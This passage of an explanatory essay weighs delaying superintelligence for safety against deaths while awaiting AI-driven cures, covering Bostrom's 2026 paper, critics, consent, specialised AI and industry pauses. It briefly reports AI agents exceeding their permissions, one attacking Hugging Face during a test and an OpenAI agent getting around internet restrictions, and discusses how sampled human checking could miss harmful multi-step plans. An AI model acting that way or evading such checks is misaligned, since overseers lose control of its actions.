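- **They assume that populations grow too fast.** Settlers would probably fill up one planet before moving to the next. *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, applies this to a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. If each planet takes 1,000 years to settle, the model favours work on extinction risk only when the risk per century is below about 0.145%, almost ten times lower than before.

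In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, Thorstad makes an exception for the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. A controlled superintelligence is one of the few things that might make this true. His objection is therefore weaker against work to make the launch of superintelligence safer than against most other work on extinction risk.

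*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate that 10⁵² people could live in the future. Even a small chance of reaching a future that large can outweigh everything else. For example, if humanity has a 1% chance of becoming safe for a billion years, cutting today's risk by one percentage point still adds 100,000 years to humanity's expected future.

Such calculations can also lead to absurd results. Haggstrom (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. On the largest estimates of future population, even that chance would amount to trillions of deaths on average. He sees much to like in longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, but thinks the case for caution about AI doesn't need it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive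 already amounts to 8,000 deaths on average.

### People who may never exist

Defenders of the person-affecting view reply that nobody is worse off for never having existed. A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong that child. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people who die.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that if people alive today might survive to enjoy the distant future, perhaps because nanotechnology had stopped ageing, someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance deaths from old age against the risk of extinction. He works out that balance in detail in his 2026 paper.

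He also described the view's main difficulty in a footnote to the 2003 paper. Almost any large decision changes when people conceive their children, so different sperm fertilise different eggs and different people are born. Suppose a rushed cure for ageing left behind a poison that gave everyone born after 2150 a painful disease. Without the rush, those particular people would never have existed. If their lives were still worth living, the rush harmed none of them. Most people would say that leaving the poison was still wrong, but this is hard to explain on a strict person-affecting view.

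A reader of the 2026 paper objected that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to justify risking their descendants' existence. Suppose people in 1500 with 30 years left had been offered a potion with a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 97% chance of killing everyone. By this reasoning they should have drunk it, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42, which is more than 30. A defender could answer that no alchemist had a credible potion, whereas AI might cure ageing. But that answer concerns only the odds, and the reasoning would still give no weight to anyone born after 1500.

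Bostrom replied to this reader that governments mostly serve living citizens, and spend far less on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste than on services for today's population. That is true, but giving future people little weight is different from giving them none. The reader was confident that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they lived happily until they died.

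The impersonal view also has an uncomfortable implication. If reducing risk by one percentage point outweighs 10 million years of delay, every generation in that time should accept death from old age to make the launch that much safer.

Bostrom's 2026 paper does not settle which view should guide the decision. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, and the online version adds that this analysis "might never get done". Haggstrom objects that this lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions readers may draw, and says Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chose to publish first.

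In the online discussion, Bostrom suggested that the person-affecting view could be one part of a more complicated morality. Suppose extinction today scores 0 on both views, a safe launch today scores 1, and each view gets half the weight. If the risk starts at 20% and there are no other dangers, the best wait is then about 18 years, compared with 11 on the person-affecting view alone.

### A risk to everyone or certain death for some

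In footnote 21 of the 2026 paper, Bostrom says the catastrophe probability, R, could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. The model therefore gives the same value to two very different events: a launch in which everyone faces a chance R of dying, and one that is certain to kill a fraction R of humanity. The average life after the launch is (1 − R) × 1,400 years in both cases.

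Another reader of the paper used this to attack the whole approach. In the now-or-never model, a 97% risk of extinction is exactly as good as a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would be appalled by that plan, but for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the risk of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

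The same objection applies to the models in which people wait before launching. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best policy is to launch once the risk has fallen to 32%. The equivalent plan would kill about 2.7 billion people.

Bostrom repeated that he was not recommending a 97% risk, and said the now-or-never model omits much that matters, including how the benefits are shared. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers matched. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes, and the lottery would leave some people dead and others with 1,400 years to live.

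Bostrom is right that killing chosen victims is different from taking a risk. Countries allow road traffic knowing it will kill people, but no country would select the victims in advance. His point about inequality is weaker, because few people would prefer everyone to die just so that nobody did better than anyone else. Neither answer deals with the loss of future generations, which the person-affecting view excludes from the start.

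Public opinion on whether human extinction is uniquely bad depends on how the question is asked. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead. The share rose to about half when the researchers reminded people of the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they told them humanity would have a very good future if it survived.

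### Who has to agree

Haggstrom compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping a bridge that has begun to open, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but AI developers don't ask the people they put at risk.

Haggstrom wants democratic consent to superintelligence, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In medicine, each patient can refuse a risky treatment, but he doesn't ask for individual consent here because somebody among eight billion people would refuse. In his later essay he asks for the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population", and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

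Bostrom partly answered a similar complaint online, using the example of a heart patient. The patient makes the final decision about an operation, but it still helps to work out the risks and benefits beforehand. Bostrom also expects the real decision about AI to come from a process that is not fully legitimate, whatever philosophers recommend. His answer explains why the calculation may be useful, but not who would have the right to act on it.

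A majority would also have to agree on a limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Haggstrom warns that developers might apply such a limit separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

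No one appears to have published a survey in which the public chose between a much longer life and a stated risk of extinction. In 2013 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of American adults would not want treatment that let them live to 120 or beyond, while 38% would. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, or should never be built. These results suggest that a majority is unlikely to accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for longer life, but neither poll combined the benefit and the risk in one question.

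Waiting also harms people who did not agree to it. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Many would be old or ill, and some of them would have voted to launch. If a controlled superintelligence could have saved them, the majority that chose to wait would have imposed that loss on them.

The two choices still differ, because people normally need permission to put others in danger but not to leave them as they are. A heart patient who chooses a dangerous operation cannot have the surgeon operate on everyone else in the ward too. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on the whole ward, because it can't be launched only for those who want it.

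That difference does not justify every delay, because a government that banned a safe cure would owe dying patients a good reason. A 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is a good reason to wait. Waiting a year reduces the expected deaths from the launch by about 166 million, but about 50 million people die whom an immediate launch might have saved. At a 2% risk, the same delay would prevent about 17 million deaths and lead to about 61 million others. If narrower AI could supply the cure, fewer people would die because of the wait.

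### Who counts as worse off

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse-off favours an earlier launch, partly because they have less time to wait. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he notes that they still have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

The argument depends on how age affects who counts as worse off.

| Measure | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the launch |
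|---|---|---|
| Years left | The old | Earlier |
| Years already lived | The young | Later |
| Expected total length of life | People whose whole lives will be shortest | Depends on future death rates |
| Whether someone has reached about 70 | People under 70 | Later |

Bostrom rejects counting the years already lived when deciding who has the stronger claim to a treatment. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50. There is only one dose. He thinks the 10-year-old does not have the stronger claim just for having lived less.

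Bostrom thinks total length of life is a more plausible measure of who is worse off, and argues that in rich countries it also favours an earlier launch, because today's young people will live longer than people now around 80 if life expectancy keeps rising as it has. But at 2024 American death rates, a 20-year-old can expect to live to about 80, a 65-year-old to 85 and an 85-year-old to 92. The young are then worse off, and giving them priority favours waiting. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on decades of medical progress without superintelligence, and Olshansky's finding that gains in life expectancy have slowed counts against it.

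The view that about 70 years is a full life favours delay more strongly, because a successful launch would be worth less and the young would have far more to lose than the old. If years after 70 counted for nothing, a 20-year-old American facing the now-or-never choice should accept a risk of only about 5%, instead of 96%. Most 20-year-olds will reach 70 anyway, so a cure for ageing would add only about two years that count.

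The study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, which Bostrom cites as evidence against this view, also found that the people who made decisions for the patients underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep living. The survivors were even less willing to give up time alive for better health when researchers asked them again a year later.

This is good evidence that life after 80 can be worth a great deal to the person living it. It does not settle what is fair between generations, because someone can want to live to 200 and still think a child should have the chance to reach 70 first.

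## Getting the medicine without losing control

Fewer people will die while waiting for a safer superintelligence if patients get good treatments in the meantime. Bostrom thinks these treatments could come from ordinary research, from AI well short of superintelligence, or from specialised uses of a very capable system that its developers have not fully released. If any of these approaches worked well enough against cancer and ageing, people would not have to accept a dangerous launch to get the cures.

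### AI that only does biology

The most cautious option is to build AI that does one scientific job, like AlphaFold or the models Insilico used to design rentosertib. Such systems don't make long-term plans, so they have no reason to seek power.

Specialised AI tools could bring better antibodies, gene editors and personal cancer vaccines, and they might help with ageing too. In August 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that an AI model trained on protein data had redesigned two of the proteins used to reprogram cells. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised some markers of reprogramming to more than 50 times the level the natural proteins produced. This was the companies' own result, and it does not show that the proteins would be safe or useful in people.

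If we relied on specialised tools, people would still have to choose which questions to ask, and drug development most often goes wrong in the choice of target. We would therefore give up much of the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects.

General models may also prove better at biology. OpenAI built the protein model from a small version of GPT-4o, a general language model. A general system can read the literature, plan an experiment, write the software to analyse it and run AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape. If general systems keep improving, patients will lose more each year under a rule that allows only specialised ones, and companies will have a stronger reason to break it.

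Specialised AI has little ability to escape human control, but people can misuse it. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained on more than nine trillion letters of DNA. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported that they had used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics. To make misuse harder, Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. James Black and colleagues then showed that further training on human viruses could restore some of the missing ability. Anyone can download the model, so its developers can't prevent such training.

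### A scientist that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build AI that understands the world without acting on it. He and his colleagues set out the idea, which they call Scientist AI, in a February 2025 paper. In June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

One part of the system would propose theories to explain the available data, and the other would answer questions using those theories, weighted by their probability. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will shrink a tumour. The system assigns a 70% probability to one theory of the disease, and the drug has a 60% chance of working if that theory is true. If the only rival theory is true, the chance is 10%. The system would answer 45% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). It could also suggest the experiment that would best distinguish the two theories.

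This could help researchers choose better targets for both cancer and ageing. But people or other machines would have to carry out every experiment, so research would move more slowly than with Amodei's virtual biologist.

A system that only predicts has no goal that would lead it to resist being switched off. But someone could turn it into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and carries out that action. It could also answer questions about weapons. Training might also give it unintended goals, which Bengio's team hopes to prevent by training it only to estimate probabilities accurately, not to bring about results. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it cannot show that this would work in a very capable system.

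### General AI kept in the laboratory

Developers could instead use a general AI for medical research only, with people approving what it does. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco, described an early system of this kind called Robin, which it built from general language models. Robin suggested that ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, might treat a form of macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Human scientists did the experiments, using cells rather than patients, and Robin analysed the results and proposed what to try next.

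A much more capable version could do most of what Amodei expects of a virtual biologist, including finding targets, but the work would be slower and outside scientists would have less access. If the AI proposed 1,000 laboratory steps a day and a person needed an hour to check each one, checking them all would take 125 people working eight hours a day. A smaller team that checked a random tenth of the steps would miss a harmful three-step plan 73% of the time.

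Bengio suggests that a Scientist AI could do some of this checking. It would estimate the chance that each proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was above a set limit.

We could still lose control of an AI that is kept in the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test and had no permission to use the internet. A supervisor may also be unable to tell what an unfamiliar molecule or gene will do in the body. The safest arrangement would limit what the AI could order or build, as well as what it could say.

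### Building it, then waiting

Bostrom would prefer to pause after developers have built a very capable system but before they release it, when they can study the system itself. Amodei (2026) gives a similar reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for having rejected a pause in 2023. He writes that studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

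There is a small precedent for withholding an AI model. Tech Trenches' critical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

A pause of this kind does not permanently give up any treatment, and the finished system could work on cancer and ageing in the meantime. But each experiment gives the system another way to affect the outside world, so the more medical work it does, the less it is on hold. Spies could also steal the system, or a competitor could release something similar first.

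### What a year's delay costs

About 62 million people die each year. Delaying a cure by one year could lead to at most that many extra deaths, and only if the cure would have prevented every death in the world from its first day. The next table gives upper limits for less complete cures, using Aubrey de Grey's estimate that about two-thirds of deaths have causes related to ageing.

| What the treatment prevents | Most deaths from a one-year delay |
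|---|---|
| Every death | 62 million |
| Deaths related to ageing | 41 million |
| Deaths from cancer | 10 million |
| Deaths from cancer, for half the world's patients | 5 million |

Trials and distribution would spread these losses over many years. Suppose a cure for everything needs seven years of trials and then reaches the world's population evenly over ten years. Starting a year late would cause no extra deaths in the first seven years, then about 6 million a year for a decade. Ten years after the original start date, the delay would have caused about 15 million deaths. The total would reach 62 million only after 18 years, and only if no other treatment had arrived by then.

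Real distribution can be slower still. Effective combinations of HIV drugs arrived in 1996, but in 2010 only about a quarter of people with HIV were taking them.

Pausing AI for a year would also delay most treatments by less than a year, because researchers would keep working with the tools they had. If better AI would make drug discovery s times faster, a year without it would delay a project still in discovery by 1 − 1/s years. That is nearly ten months for a fivefold speed-up and six months for a twofold one. A drug already in trials might not be delayed. Only a treatment that nobody could discover without the new AI would be delayed by a full year.

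The fewer lives a delay loses, the less it has to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. If the only people lost to a year's delay were the 10 million who die of cancer, it would have to cut that risk by 0.12 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today.

Better medicine would likewise reduce the number of deaths during a delay. If researchers halved the world's death rate without superintelligence, a year's delay would lead to at most 31 million deaths. Bostrom accepts this, and in the online discussion of his paper he called progress in longevity medicine a good way to increase how long it is best to wait. He said the same of cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough to be revived, but hardly anyone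 uses them.

He doubts that anti-ageing treatments will arrive soon. Technical progress has been slow, trials take years, and expensive treatments would take even longer to reach most of the world. He thinks a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. If the death rate changes sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, he expects it to rise, perhaps because of new weapons or war.

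The human evidence so far supports his doubt. But he judges the alternative more strictly than superintelligence. Trials and distribution would also delay treatments that a superintelligence invented, yet in his main models, the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds.

### The calls to slow down

In October 2025 more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities, including Prince Harry and the Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a halt to the development of superintelligence in a statement, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, says it calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

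The organisers of the call for a prohibition do not accept that it would mean abandoning patients. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, they ask for controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health and other fields. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, says many people want powerful AI for medicine but not AI designed to replace them. How much patients would lose under a prohibition depends on how far specialised tools fall short of general ones.

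Amodei's September 2026 essay argued for slowing AI development without stopping it. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. He still hoped AI would cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and gave personal reasons for urgency. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

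OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Amodei's condition was that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

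OpenAI had already paused some work by then. In August it said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, Axios reported. After an agent got around its internet restrictions in September, the company announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January, and might delay it further. It had also paused the general release of new frontier (most capable) models. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continued and that Anthropic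 was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and related work.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for 14 days after training it. During that time it may use the model for safety and security research, once it has confirmed that in-house use is safe. The ban covers only research on making AI more capable, so it would not directly affect cancer research. It would harm patients only if it delayed better models and the treatments they might help to find.

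In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he began as a biologist looking for treatments and moved into AI because he thought it would speed up that work. He argues that developers and governments can change the odds of an AI disaster, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

Several critics thought Amodei's measures were far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models remain once AI begins to improve itself without people. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add about 12 to 18 months over six generations, close to the year or two he asked for in September.

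Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risks very small.

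Another problem, raised by Tech Trenches, is that outsiders cannot check a delay when the company sets both the old date and the new one. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. This could help if METR can see the training plans and report on them freely.

Some opponents of a pause compare a government that blocks medical AI to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Supporters of a pause answer that the disease, not the government, kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to a cure whose development endangers everyone else. The comparison is a stronger argument against banning safe medical tools than against delaying the launch of a dangerous system.

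### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. These are the most important for the choice between cures and safety:

- **It comes too early.** People see no benefit and refuse to pause later, when it would help more.
- **The rules miss the danger.** Companies fill in forms, and useful applications slow down while the real risks remain.
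- **The work moves elsewhere.** Less careful companies or countries carry on, perhaps in secret. If the rules exempt national security, research may shift to the military.
- **Progress piles up.** Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. If they tripled what a given budget could achieve each year, a three-year pause could end in a 27-fold jump.
- **Other dangers continue.** The world stays exposed to existing AI, engineered diseases and other threats that a safe superintelligence might have reduced.
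- **It never ends.** A temporary ban becomes permanent, and nobody gets the benefits.

He compares the last danger to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may prefer to wait a little longer, even if nobody has changed their mind. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group would have good reason to wait for decades.

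Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, and some kinds of pause risk them more than others. If the leading company pauses voluntarily, no new authority is needed to enforce the delay, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause is unlikely to become permanent, but it would also be short, because Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months. An international ban could last for the many years that Lifland wants, but it would need strict inspections to stop countries from cheating. Bostrom fears that such a system could make the ban permanent or grow into a global tyranny.

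He sees more promise in a limited agreement if the United States and China are nearly equal in AI when dangerous systems are close to being built. Both countries could stop large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest data centres were idle.

Governments could also allow development only when a system meets safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better than a ban in theory, but that the standards would be hard to write. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block models whose capabilities have advanced faster than their safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he does not say where to set the thresholds.
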